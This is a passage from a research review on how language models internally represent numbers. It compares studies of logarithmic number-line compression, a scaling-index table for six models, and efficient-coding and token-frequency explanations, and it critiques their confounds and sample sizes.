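The exponential kernel treats both ends of the list alike, but several studies find that large numbers are closer together than small ones, as on the roughly logarithmic mental number line that psychologists attribute to people.

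AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, took groups of numbers near successive powers of ten and gave models prompts that repeated a few numbers and left the last repetition unfinished. They projected the internal states at the final equals sign onto one direction and measured the steps between successive groups. Their scaling index is the ratio of each step to the one before. It is 10 for an evenly spaced line, 1 for a logarithmic line and below 1 for stronger compression.

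They found the direction using either the first principal component or partial least squares (PLS), which finds a direction that predicts the number's value. To control for token length, they used random letter strings as long as the numbers. The rank correlation in the table measures how well the projection keeps the numbers in order.

| Model | Index, principal component | Rank correlation | Index, letter strings | Index, PLS |
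|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.21 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.33 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 1.93 |

The measured compression depends heavily on the method. Mistral's number line is logarithmic by one measure and stretched beyond even spacing by the other, with a standard deviation of 8.28. In Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers are barely in order along the principal component, so the index computed from it means little. In Pythia, letter strings give the same index as numbers and are nearly as well ordered, although their component explains only 16% of the variance, compared with 31% for numbers.

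The number of digits is a particularly awkward confound because a direction that recorded nothing else would space 10, 100 and 1,000 equally, giving an index of exactly 1. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) found that models' judgements of how similar two numbers are mix logarithmic distance with the number of characters one must change to turn one number into the other.

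Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tried to separate a number's size from its number of digits, using 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, distances between internal states had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with differences between the numbers' logarithms, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for differences between the numbers themselves. The logarithm accounted for 55–63% of the variation in distances, and the number of digits for 8–15%. But changing the states along the size direction affected the model's comparisons mainly in early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest. In later layers, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random direction.

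### Two ways frequency could set the spacing

Cacioli explains the compression by efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience in which a system with limited capacity gives more resolution to common values. If resolution is proportional to a number's frequency, and the frequency of N falls as 1/N, positions follow the logarithm of N. In 6.0 million integers from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training text, frequency fell as N^−0.773. With that frequency, positions should grow as N^0.227, with a scaling index of about 1.7. The models compress numbers more than this. GPT-2 Large's index was 0.58, and the power Cacioli fitted to the model states was about 0.01, which is practically a logarithm.

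Token frequency could also produce a logarithmic number line more directly. If one direction in the embeddings stores the logarithm of token frequency, a power law places N at −0.773 × log N plus a constant. This line is exactly logarithmic, with an index of 1, whatever the exponent, because the exponent only changes the line's length. Under this explanation, number lines should be equally compressed in models trained on different texts.

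Neither route is the same as the counting theory, because M* divides out how common each number is. Compression also occurs where no integer tokens are involved. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a model tracks the number of characters in a line of text and found that features for larger counts respond to wider ranges of counts. How often "60" appears in text is unlikely to explain this widening.

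### Four corpora and nine models

In an ICML 2026 workshop paper, *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues tested the link between number frequency and the number line across training texts. They counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four documented corpora and fitted a power law, count(N) ∝ N^α, to each. For nine base models trained on these corpora, they projected the states for numerical prompts onto one principal component and estimated a scaling factor, where smaller values mean more compression.

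Number lines were less compressed when large integers were more common in the corpus. Models with less compressed number lines were also better at choosing the larger of two numbers. The abstract gives the direction of these relations but no fitted exponents or correlation coefficient, and it describes the evidence as correlational.

The main advantage of this study is that its counts come from the text its models were trained on. Cacioli used one corpus as a stand-in for the training text of Llama and Mistral, and a single exponent isn't enough to compute a correlation. The direction of the result agrees with efficient coding, which predicts an index of 10^(1 + α), and disagrees with the log-frequency explanation. One could also use the four exponents to check the predicted values.

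The nine models were trained on only four corpora and share four values of α, so the effective sample is closer to four than to nine. A random ranking of the corpora would match the predicted order one time in 24, or about 4%. Models trained on the same corpus also tend to share a developer, a tokenizer and a design, any of which could affect the spacing. A corpus with more code and mathematics may have a flatter distribution of integers and also give a model more training in comparing them.

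The link to comparison accuracy has a similar problem. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, by Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, had already linked models' accuracy on numerical questions to how often the terms occur in the training text. A corpus with more large integers could therefore improve comparisons even if the geometry played no part.

Comparisons within one model would provide many more data points. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) makes such comparisons for factual relations and finds that a relation is more likely to have a linear representation when its terms are common in the training text. For numbers, years are a natural test, because integers around 2000 are much more common than a smooth power law predicts. If frequency determines resolution, those integers should be more widely spaced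 than integers around 3000, even in prompts unrelated to dates.

The ten Transformers that Fu and colleagues trained allow an even cleaner test. Each number token appeared equally often in all ten training sets, but the words and numbers around it differed. If token frequency alone determines the spacing, the scaling index should be the same in all ten models, including the one trained on randomly redrawn numbers.
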